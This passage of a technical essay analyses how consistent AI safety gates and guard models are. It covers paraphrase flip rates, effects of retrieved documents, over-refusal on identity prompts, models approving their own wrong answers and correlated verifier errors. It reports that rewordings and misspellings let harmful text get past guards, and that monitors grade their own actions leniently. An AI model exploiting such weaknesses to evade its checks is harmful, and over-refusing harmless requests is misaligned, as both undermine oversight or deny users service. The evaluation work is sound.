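A gate that occasionally flips can pass a test by luck. If its true flip rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent pairs contain no flips is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% for 300 pairs gives

(1 − *r*)^300 = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.01.

A gate that flips on 1% of pairs would get through a test of 300 pairs without a flip about one time in twenty. When a test finds no flips, dividing three by the number of pairs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true flip rate. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 pairs without a flip, the true rate could still be about 10%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

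The pairs must be independent for this to work. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are much closer to ten pairs than to 300, because a gate that handles one version of a request well will probably do the same with the others. Like the bound on the error rate, the result applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

The same rule applies to any other fault a test fails to find. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% for Llama 3 8B on XSTest, with a margin of error of 0.00. The usual formula for the margin returns zero whenever the count is zero. But XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

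### Rewording the text

*Guarding the Meaning* tested how sensitive six guard models from 2024 were to paraphrasing. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to prompts from a hate-speech dataset, reworded each response several times, and checked that the rewordings kept the meaning. Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the cutoff between the two verdicts. The table shows how often at least one rewording got a different verdict from the original, grouped by the original's score.

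| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Ambiguous responses often flip, as expected, because a small change in score can take them across 0.5. Responses that a guard rated confidently safe almost never flipped, but at least a third of those it rated confidently unsafe did. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous for a company that relies on the guard to block harmful text, because a rewording can get the text through. However, round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some guards' flip rates for confidently unsafe responses are based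 on few examples.

Flip rates by confidence band can also change when no verdict does. *Guarding the Meaning* tried a standard correction for overconfidence, which moves all scores toward 0.5 without taking any across it, so every verdict stayed the same. ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the ambiguous band still fell from 51% to 3%, because the correction moved stable responses into that band and diluted the unstable ones. Testers who report flip rates by band should therefore also report them for each side of the decision threshold, since this kind of correction can't move responses across it.

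To reduce the flips, the study fine-tuned each guard to give every version of a response the same target score. To set the target, the method converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are skewed. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few score much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly toward "unsafe". For example, if five versions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95, the average is 0.45, close to a "safe" verdict. The skew-aware target is 0.15, so training doesn't pull the low scores up toward the two high ones.

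This method lowered flip rates without lowering accuracy. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the guards and fell by 0.1 points for Granite Guardian 2B. Using the mean or the median as the target did reduce average accuracy. A gate can still be inaccurate after a large fall in its flip rate. ShieldGemma 2B had the biggest relative improvement, with its average flip rate down 81%, but it was right on only 49% of the benchmark.

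The improvement in consistency is also less certain than the averages suggest. The study's headline figure weights the three bands equally, regardless of how many responses each contains. When the study split the responses at 0.5, the flip rate among responses initially labelled unsafe fell for all six guards, but the rate among those initially labelled safe rose for five of them. For ShieldGemma 2B, the unsafe group's rate fell from 64% to 34% and the safe group's rose from 0.8% to 3.6%. Its total number of flips therefore rose if it labelled fewer than about 8% of the responses unsafe both before and after training.

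In 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the general-purpose guards they tested were much less sensitive to wording, but part of the difference is due to method. They subtracted a baseline, whereas *Guarding the Meaning* counted any flip within a set. They also reworded the requests to an agent, not the text that the guard had to judge.

### Adding harmless documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents related to a user's request and adds them to the prompt. If the documents are harmless, they shouldn't affect whether the request is safe. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such documents change a guard's verdict. They used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, as well as OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards. For each of 6,795 harmful requests,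 they compared each guard's verdict on the request alone with its verdict on the request plus five Wikipedia passages.

The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from about 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. When the guards judged a model's response instead of the request, the average was 8.4%. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest guard on requests but the least steady on responses, so a company can't assume that a guard that is steady in one role will be steady in the other.

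Because all the requests were harmful, She and colleagues could tell which flips introduced errors. On average, 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When they repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, only 33% did. The passages seem to have pushed the guards toward "safe" in both tests, which made them more accurate on harmless requests but less accurate on harmful ones. The flip rate alone would not have shown this, since it was similar in the two tests (about 11% and 14%).

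These rates compare single verdicts and don't subtract a noise floor. The guards ran at temperature zero, but Larsen's results show that this doesn't guarantee repeatable output. The direction of the flips is a partial check on this noise. If the passages had no effect, random variation would make as many wrong verdicts right as right verdicts wrong. Since 28% of the flips went in one direction, noise can explain at most about 56% of all flips, and the passages must account for at least 44%.

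One passage caused most of the flips, and going from one to ten added few. Random passages also caused flips, so the problem isn't limited to relevant documents. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five when they judged requests, but raised the share of harmful flips for four. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on responses.

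### Requests about different groups of people

A tester can check whether a gate treats groups of people alike by taking one request, changing only the group it mentions, and comparing the verdicts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared groups without such pairs. Its main source, ToxiGen, contains different prompts about each of 13 groups, so a difference in refusals could come from the prompts rather than the group.

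The study corrects for one such difference. If more of the prompts about a group are toxic, models will refuse more of them for that reason alone. The study calculates what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same proportion of toxic prompts as the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, this changed the rate by up to 1.16 percentage points. But the correction treats all toxic prompts as equivalent, and those about one group may be more subtle or more extreme than those about another.

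Only one model's results, Airavata's, clearly support the study's conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata produced harmful content for 8.99% of the prompts about mental disability and 2.58% of those about Asian people, but its rate for physical disability was unremarkable. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jewish people (0.59%).

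Small differences like these may disappear under a different judge. Two models judged every response, and their estimates of harmful compliance were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate was 0.11% under the first judge and 1.12% under the second. Under the first judge, its rates for the 13 groups ranged from 0.04% to 0.20%, so the choice of judge changed the measured rate far more than the choice of group did.

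The evidence on excessive refusals is stronger, because the judges agreed closely about them (*r* = 0.990). Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.61% for ToxiGen as a whole. Llama 3 8B refused a message whose writer said they were proud to be Jewish. A matched test would send the same message with only the identity changed, which could show whether the identity caused the refusal.

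### When the variants don't match

A flip is evidence of an error only if the two cases really match. Whoever writes or approves the variants can be wrong about this, and when a gate is fairly consistent, even a few bad pairs can distort the result. Suppose a gate flips on 2% of properly matched pairs, but 5% of the pairs in the test differ in some relevant fact, and the gate correctly gives different verdicts on half of those. The measured flip rate is then

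0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%,

and more than half of the apparent errors are correct decisions.

*Guarding the Meaning* lists "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", but the paraphrase excludes only people without permission, while the original excludes everyone. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the original 0.21 and the paraphrase 0.90, which counts as a severe flip but may be a reasonable distinction. Training on such pairs to repair the guard can do further damage. After this training, the guard scored the paraphrase 0.44, just on the unsafe side, although it would be harmless in most contexts.

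The same model wrote and approved the paraphrases. To validate it, the study gave it 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the 301 pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 193 as very similar, a precision of 64%. The study's main text cites a precision of over 90%, but the model reached that only when it rejected more than 93% of the good pairs.

The share of mismatched paraphrases in the guard test was probably lower than 36%, because three-quarters of the validation pairs weren't equivalent, whereas most deliberate paraphrases probably are. The model missed 10% of the mismatched pairs (108 of 1,041) and wrongly flagged 43% of the equivalent ones (145 of 338). If 90% of the paraphrases it saw were good and it made errors at the same rates, about 2% of those it accepted would be mismatched. With ten paraphrases in a set, 18% of the sets would then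 contain at least one mismatch, which is enough to record a flip.

Bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of the study's results. The study also used two small sets of paraphrases that people had written and checked, one of which contained refusals. Llama Guard 3 8B gave these refusals high safety scores on average. But for at least one prompt, it scored "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" 0.96 lower than the reference refusal, almost the full width of the scale.

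A tester can avoid the problem by using changes that are guaranteed to preserve the relevant facts, such as swapping the endpoints of a route or changing the spacing of a request. Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. For the office agent, a template could replace Dana with another named recipient, or the Q3 summary with another file that contains no customer data. But a template that only swaps names would never produce Monday's and Thursday's requests, which differ in how the user expresses a need. It is also easier to tune a gate to a fixed set of templates.

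Testers can find more possible inconsistencies with freer rewordings, but people have to check them. Fluri and colleagues suggest the same compromise, using looser relations to find more possible violations and then having a person examine them. The workload is manageable when flips are rare, since 1,000 pairs with a 4% flip rate produce only 40 disputes. The tester should also have people check a random sample of the pairs that didn't flip. If some of those pairs are mismatched, the gate may have given the same verdict to cases that deserved different ones, an error that can't be detected by counting flips.

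## Why a system misses its own inconsistent decisions

A test with matched cases needs someone outside the gate to write the pairs and compare the verdicts. It would be cheaper to ask the model behind the gate to look for its own contradictions. The case against relying on that has three premises:

1. Inconsistency is a relation between decisions, so a gate that sees one case at a time has nothing to compare.
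2. Models describe their own decision rules imperfectly, so a gate can't reliably find its bad decisions by checking them against its own account of the rule.
3. Models tend to accept their own errors when they review them.

Nobody seems to have tested all three explanations on one gate. The first follows from logic alone. The evidence for the other two comes from different sets of models, and much of it concerns answers to questions rather than gating decisions.

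### One case at a time

When the office agent's gate handles Thursday's request, it has the message, the file and the company's rule, none of which mentions Monday. Suppose one gate denies both messages and another allows Monday's but denies Thursday's. Only the first is consistent, but a reviewer who sees only Thursday's case gets the same material from either gate and has to reach the same finding about both. A more capable reviewer would have the same problem, because the case doesn't include Monday's decision.

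The exception is a reviewer that can work out the right verdict for every case. At least one verdict in a flip is wrong, so this reviewer would catch the flip by finding the wrong verdict. But a gate with that ability would rarely have flipped.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta and Henzinger, 2025) proposes a monitor with the memory that such a gate lacks. The monitor runs outside a deployed model, stores each input and output, and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. For each new decision, it must find all the earlier inputs within a fixed distance of the new one. Comparing every pair among *n* decisions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for a thousand decisions and about 500 billion for a million. Much of the work is therefore in making the search fast enough to run alongside the model.

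The company could instead give the gate the same memory, by adding past decisions to its prompt or letting it search its own logs. This would expose some faults, such as different verdicts on identical requests, which a plain text comparison could find without any judgement.

Monday's and Thursday's requests are harder to check because someone has to decide whether they match. Suppose the gate really did deny Thursday's send for the reason it gave, that the user had only reported someone's need. If it compares the two messages, it will probably find the same difference and conclude that the verdicts are compatible. Memory gives the gate access to the earlier request, but the gate still uses the same judgement that produced the flip to decide whether the verdicts are inconsistent.

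Memory can also hide flips if the gate uses its earlier verdicts as precedents. A flip contains exactly one error. If the gate copies its first verdict instead, the pair contains either none or two, so if that verdict is right with probability *p*, the expected number of errors is

2(1 − *p*),

which is below one only if *p* is above ½. At *p* = ½, copying removes every flip and leaves the error rate where it was. The verdict on both requests also depends on which one happened to arrive first.

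A gate with a memory may still catch its own inconsistent decisions. With the two messages side by side, a model may detect that both users named Dana, even if it missed this when it read Thursday's message alone. How likely that is depends on how well models can identify the rules they follow and how they treat their own past output.

### Imperfect accounts of the rule

If a gate could describe its decision rule exactly, a tester could use that description to find which details affect its verdicts. Mittal's four-step Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit measures how far models are from this by comparing their stated policies with their behaviour.

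1. In a fresh conversation, the tester asks the model five questions about one category of harm: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and what its policy is in one sentence.
2. A judge model classifies the answers. An *absolute* rule refuses everything in the category. A *conditional* rule refuses unless some stated condition holds, and an *adaptive* rule also depends on framing. If the answers are too vague to test, the rule is *opaque*.
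3. In new conversations that don't mention the stated policy, the model responds to benchmark prompts. A keyword search labels most responses as refusals or compliance, and the judge model settles the unclear ones.
4. Fixed rules turn the stated policy into a predicted response to each prompt and compare it with the observed one.

The score for a model *m* and a category *c* is

score(*m*, *c*) = (prompts where prediction and behaviour agree) / (prompts for which the stated rule makes a prediction).

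A model's overall score is the average over the categories with a testable rule. Mittal collected 47,496 responses across the four models and 45 categories. The last two columns below give refusal rates on the clearly harmful prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, as written and after linguistic changes such as misspelling, dialect and translation.

| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Overall score | Refused, original | Refused, altered |
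|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten prompts in that category, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the path to enlightenment. Most people would call the post harmless and fault the stated policy rather than the behaviour. Mittal accepts that the structured questions may push models to state more absolute commitments than they otherwise would. A gate that checked its decisions against this policy would have reported ten faults, though there may have been none.

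The overall scores are less informative than they look. All three kinds of testable rule predict a refusal on SORRY-Bench, and all 14,072 mismatches came from that benchmark. A model that refused every SORRY-Bench prompt would therefore have had no mismatches there, whatever policy it had stated. This makes o4-mini's score less impressive, since that model also refused every prompt in OR-Bench, a set of requests that look toxic but are harmless. Some of its refusals may have come from Microsoft's Azure service, where Mittal ran the models. Mittal counted a prompt blocked by Azure's content filter as a refusal by the model, which may have no information about the filter.

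Another problem is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models under evaluation, so it assessed some of its own output. Mittal describes it as external to them. It classified the rules and settled the unclear responses. The effect on the classification of rules seems small. When GPT-4o classified all 180 rules again, it agreed on 156 of them (86.7%), including 43 of DeepSeek's own 45. Most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini's rules. GPT-4o labelled another 13 of these opaque, so o4-mini may have been unable to state a testable rule for more than half of the categories. No second judge checked the responses, but treating partial compliance more strictly or more leniently changed the scores by at most 0.008.

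In the audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule for 34 categories, which implies that wording makes no difference. Yet altering the wording of prompts cut its refusals from 66% to 14%. A gate that relied on a self-description like this to decide where it might be inconsistent would rule out rewording as a cause and miss these flips. The true drop may be smaller, because the refusal phrases that Mittal gives as examples are all in English. If the full list of 48 is too, a refusal written in Chinese would usually count as compliance.

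Describing a policy in the abstract may be harder than predicting a decision on a particular request. Gondil (2026) tested such predictions in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*. Each model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The table gives the share of correct predictions, overall and by how often the model refused the request.

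| Model | Overall | Refused 0–20% | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Overall, these models predicted their own refusals fairly well. Each request had three wordings, so a refusal rate of 20–40% means that the model refused one wording and accepted two, and a rate of 60–80% means that it refused two and accepted one. The two middle columns therefore show the requests on which the model flipped. But a model that made the same prediction for all three wordings could be right about two of them, or 67%, without ever predicting a flip. The Claude models did 8 to 12 percentage points better than that, GPT-5.2 about matched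 it, and Llama matched it in one column and fell short in the other.

Gondil argues that this isn't strictly a failure of self-knowledge, since variable behaviour is harder to predict. That is fair, because if part of the variation is random, self-knowledge can't predict it. Either way, someone looking for inconsistent decisions can't rely on the model to identify the requests on which its decision changes.

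Stated confidence may still help to narrow the search for errors. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. These figures imply that its other predictions were right only about 80% of the time and contained two-thirds of its errors. A company could send those cases to a person. The same approach would have failed with Llama, whose most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions as a whole. It would also have missed the 80% of GPT-5.2's errors that the model made at its highest confidence.

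A company could also ask the gate what would have changed its verdict. A useful answer has to be valid, meaning that the change would alter the verdict, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would do so. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between the two. By default, models tended to propose changes that were valid only in a trivial way. After Thursday's denial, for example, a gate might answer that it would have allowed the send if the user had named the recipient, confirmed the address, attached a manager's approval and removed all the figures. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that "send to Dana" would have been enough. To answer well, a model has to predict its own behaviour on the altered case. The models didn't do this unprompted, and instructing them to do it didn't significantly improve their answers.

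### Leniency toward its own errors

A gate that can't predict its mistakes might still recognise them afterwards. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VeriMap, a framework for auditing how well models check their own answers. Six small open-weight vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without being told where the answers came from.

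On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. A lenient judge would accept just as many no matter which model wrote them, so the study also had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 judgements. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own.

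An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to 3.48, which is a probability of 78%, and an odds ratio of 8.53 raises the probability to 93%.

Most of the model's wrong answers came from how it read the image, and it read the image the same way on a second attempt. To test whether the judge was just going along with a plausible answer, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again in a fresh context. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 new answers (about 8%) were correct.

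Larger models show a similar pattern on questions without images. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged its answers. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its rejections were much more informative than its confirmations. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, while about 18% of those it confirmed were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers before the check.

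Gemma was better at rejecting other wrong answers than its own. This comparison doesn't isolate leniency toward its own answers, because a model's own errors are also the answers it found most plausible, and Gemma got better at rejecting other wrong answers as they became less plausible.

These results are about answers to questions, so applying them to gating decisions assumes that a model reviewing a verdict reads the case much as it did when it made the verdict. That seems likely for Thursday's denial, which depends on how the model understands one sentence. It also assumes that each case has a right verdict, which borderline cases don't. The size of the effect is the least likely to carry over. In a side comparison, five models missed a larger share of errors on medical images than on general ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points, so 71% is probably too high for easier material.

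One of the study's smaller tests is closer to inconsistent gating. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which the model Phi-4 had accepted one answer and submitted a conflicting answer to each. Phi-4 accepted the conflicting answer too in 187 cases (73%). When the two answers were a plain yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Phi-4 judged each answer in a separate call, so neither call contained evidence of the contradiction.

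Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied decisions that are much more like gating, such as whether to approve a code change or whether a tool call is safe. They showed a model the same action either in its own earlier turn of the conversation or in a new context, where a user presented it. Across four datasets, the models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when those actions were in their own turn. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect by itself.

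This matters when an agent acts as its own gate. If the office agent drafts an email to Dana and then judges, in the same conversation, whether the company's rule allows sending it, the agent is likely to be more lenient than if it judged the same draft in a fresh session. Its developers may not notice, because monitors are often tested on a fixed set of actions they didn't generate. Such tests overstate how reliable a monitor will be in use.

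A fresh context removes this source of leniency, but it didn't remove the preference found with VeriMap, where every judgement took place in a fresh context with the author's identity hidden. These seem to be separate effects, one caused by where the action appears in the conversation and the other by errors the model would repeat in any context.

### How far self-checking can improve

Models can learn to check their own work better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5, a small language model, on mathematics problems. One group learned to solve the problems, while the other was rewarded only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table shows how accurately the models then judged another model's solutions.

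| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to check improved self-checking in all three models, and it also made them about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Poor self-checking is therefore not a fixed property of language models. It is less clear whether the method would work for a gate. At 7 billion parameters, it was less than one point better than training to solve. More importantly, the training relied on a program that compared mathematical answers with known solutions to determine which judgements were right. Training a gate this way would require the right verdicts for thousands of gating decisions, and a company that had those could train its gate on them directly.

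Stronger models also check themselves better, at least in some cases. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to competition problems. Each model then graded the steps itself. GPT-5 graded its own steps more reliably than Gemini graded its own. Both models had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were simply hard to see.

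On most problems, each model graded a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would grade correctly exactly the share it had solved correctly, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

A model's activations may also contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in its output. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations just after each answer, before the instruction to check it, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether Gemma would confirm or reject the answer. In pairs of wrong answers where Gemma later rejected one and confirmed the other, the classifier ranked the two correctly about 96% of the time. The best prediction from outward signals, such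 as Gemma's stated confidence, did so about 72% of the time.

This is good evidence that some evaluation happens separately from producing the answer. But the classifier doesn't yet provide a way to catch the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma confirmed, because it predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer is right. When predicting which of Gemma's revised answers would be correct, the classifier's ranking was right 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

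The most direct challenge to the third premise is MirageCheck, a procedure that Jin and colleagues built to repair the failures they had found. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. Each step runs in a fresh context and sees only part of the material:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. The result is a rival answer.
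2. A *contrast* step sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask on which side the darker area lies.
3. A *measure* step sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. A *bind* step sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original answer.

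MirageCheck reduced the average miss rate from about 71–73% to 40–45%. These are ranges because two tables in the paper report different averages for the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. For the same reason, the paper gives two figures for the improvement over the best competing method, 14.6 percentage points and 19.4 points (a fall from 58.89% to 39.51%).

MirageCheck also raised the false alarm rate, which the same tables imply, from 16–19% to 36–38%, so it rejected more than a third of the correct answers. The improvement is still real, since rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random made the judgements slightly worse overall. On two of the datasets, MirageCheck took about nine calls to the model per answer. On a subset of two datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks missed 76% of the errors, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

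Hiding the answers accounts for only a small part of the improvement. In a test on one dataset, removing the contrast step raised the miss rate from 53.0% to 72.4%. Including the two competing answers in the measure step's input raised it by only 3.0 points. Telling the bind step which answer was the original raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. The measure step still wasn't told which answer was the original, so the test doesn't show the effect of full exposure. But most of the benefit seems to have come from replacing "is this answer right?" with a narrower question that could be answered from the image.

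### When a different model is needed

Much of the argument doesn't depend on the verifier being a different model. If a gate sees one case at a time, something else has to compare cases, and a program that compares log entries is enough when requests match in some mechanical way. If a gate's account of its own rule is unreliable, a tester can ignore the account and measure the gate's behaviour on matched cases. Running the same model in a fresh context can address the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

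A model repeats some of its errors even in a fresh context. On average, the six models in *Verification Mirage* accepted their own wrong answers 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10 points more often than other models' right answers, in a balanced sample of both. Using a different model as the checker should remove both differences.

| Change to the check | Fall in miss rate | Rise in false alarm rate |
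|---|---|---|
| A different model, same question | about 18 points | about 10 points |
| The same model with MirageCheck | 26 to 33 points | 17 to 22 points |

On these figures, improving the procedure helps at least as much as changing the model. The comparison is loose, because the two rows come from different samples and all six models are small. It does show that changing the model is only one way to improve a check. The study didn't try both changes together.

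The office agent example shows the limits of a better procedure. A check modelled on MirageCheck would reduce Monday's and Thursday's conflicting verdicts to one question, "Does this message say who should receive the file?" It would ask the model that question about each message separately, without showing it either verdict. If the gate denied Thursday's send out of general caution, this may be enough to expose the inconsistency. But if the model doesn't read "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, pass it on" as naming a recipient, it will give the same answer in every fresh context, and the denial will look justified. To catch that error, the company needs a checker that doesn't share the misreading, and using another model doesn't guarantee that.

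## What makes a verifier independent

A verifier can be separate from a gate in at least six respects, and most arrangements provide only some of them.

| Separation | What it means for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Weights | The verifier runs on a different model from the gate. |
| Training data | The developers of the two models trained them on different material. |
| Information | The verifier works from the original message and file, not from the gate's summary of them. |
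| Role | The verifier can report a conflict but can't change a verdict. |
| Incentives | The people responsible for the verifier gain nothing when it reports few conflicts. |
| Owner | A different organisation runs the verifier. |

A verifier with a different owner may still have the same weights as the model whose decisions it checks, because two companies can rent the same model. Models with different weights can also be more or less similar. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between models checking their own solutions, those of related models, and those of unrelated models. It treats a base model and its further-trained version as unrelated because their behaviour often differs substantially.

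All six are meant to stop the verifier from repeating the gate's mistakes. A company can measure whether the verifier repeats them, however the two are arranged.

### Checking without repairing

A company can separate roles without buying another model. In Nguyen and Tran's runtime, the admission verifier accepts a worker agent's claim of completion only if eleven conditions hold, including that the evidence meets a minimum standard and the task has a clear owner. The verifier can veto a claim, but it can't change the work. If the work is recoverable, the system assigns an owner and a next action, and the repaired version has to pass the same check.

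Nguyen and Tran argue that a verifier that repairs work stops being independent. If it quietly fixed a faulty patch and recorded a success, no one could tell from the log whether it had checked the patch or repaired it. Their admission verifier is a gate, but the argument applies equally to a verifier that checks a gate.

Suppose the office agent's verifier notices the conflict between Monday and Thursday, changes Thursday's denial to an allow, and records that the verdicts now agree. The verifier has now made a verdict that nobody else has checked. If it misread the rule when making the change, it will probably misread it again when confirming the result. The change also removes the conflict from the log, so a later audit can't find it. A verifier that only reports the conflict leaves both verdicts in the log for someone else to resolve.

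The case study doesn't test this argument. Of 1,800 checks with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in acceptance, but only 17 of the recorded checks came from production. The study also included no comparison with a verifier that could make repairs. A verifier that can only read may still share all of the worker's misunderstandings, because separating the roles preserves whatever independence the verifier already has but doesn't add any.

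### When both checkers miss the same fault

Suppose the gate misses a share *p* of the requests it should deny, and the verifier misses a share *q* of the same requests. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a share *pq*. The error correlation *r* measures how far the real overlap departs from this. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, "the gate missed it" and "the verifier missed it":

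*r* = (share both miss − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Rearranging gives

share both miss = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If each checker misses 10% of the faults, the square root is 0.09. The share of faults that both miss is then 1% at *r* = 0, 2.9% at *r* = 0.21 and 6.0% at *r* = 0.56, so the verifier misses 10%, 29% or 60% of the faults that the gate misses. The values 0.21 and 0.56 come from a study of language-model judges discussed below.

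Correlation matters more as the checkers improve. If each misses one fault in a thousand, both will miss the same fault one time in a million when their misses are uncorrelated, but 211 times in a million when *r* = 0.21. For checkers with the same miss rate *p*, the verifier also misses a share *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of the faults the gate misses, and this share is never less than *r*.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports that two agents in a triage system were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 cases. If their errors had been independent, both agents would have been wrong on 3.8% of the cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.61, and both were wrong on 13.4%. Comparing the agents' answers was a poor way to find the system's errors, because 57% of those errors occurred when the agents agreed.

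That correlation, like most published values, covers errors of every kind. The formula for joint misses needs the correlation among real faults alone, so a published value gives only an approximation.

Shared errors also have a small benefit, because they reduce the number of sound cases that are investigated. Suppose the company investigates whenever either checker flags a case, and each checker wrongly flags 10% of sound cases. The company will investigate 19% of sound cases if the false alarms are independent, and 17% if their correlation is 0.21.

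### A person and a classifier

A person and a language model differ in far more ways than two language models do, but they can still miss the same things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The classifier that approves or blocks commands in auto mode judged the same commands.

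| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137† | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110† | 910† |
| Total | 937 | 116† | 1,053 |

The figures marked † and the comparisons below are calculated from figures Anthropic reports. People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%), but 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

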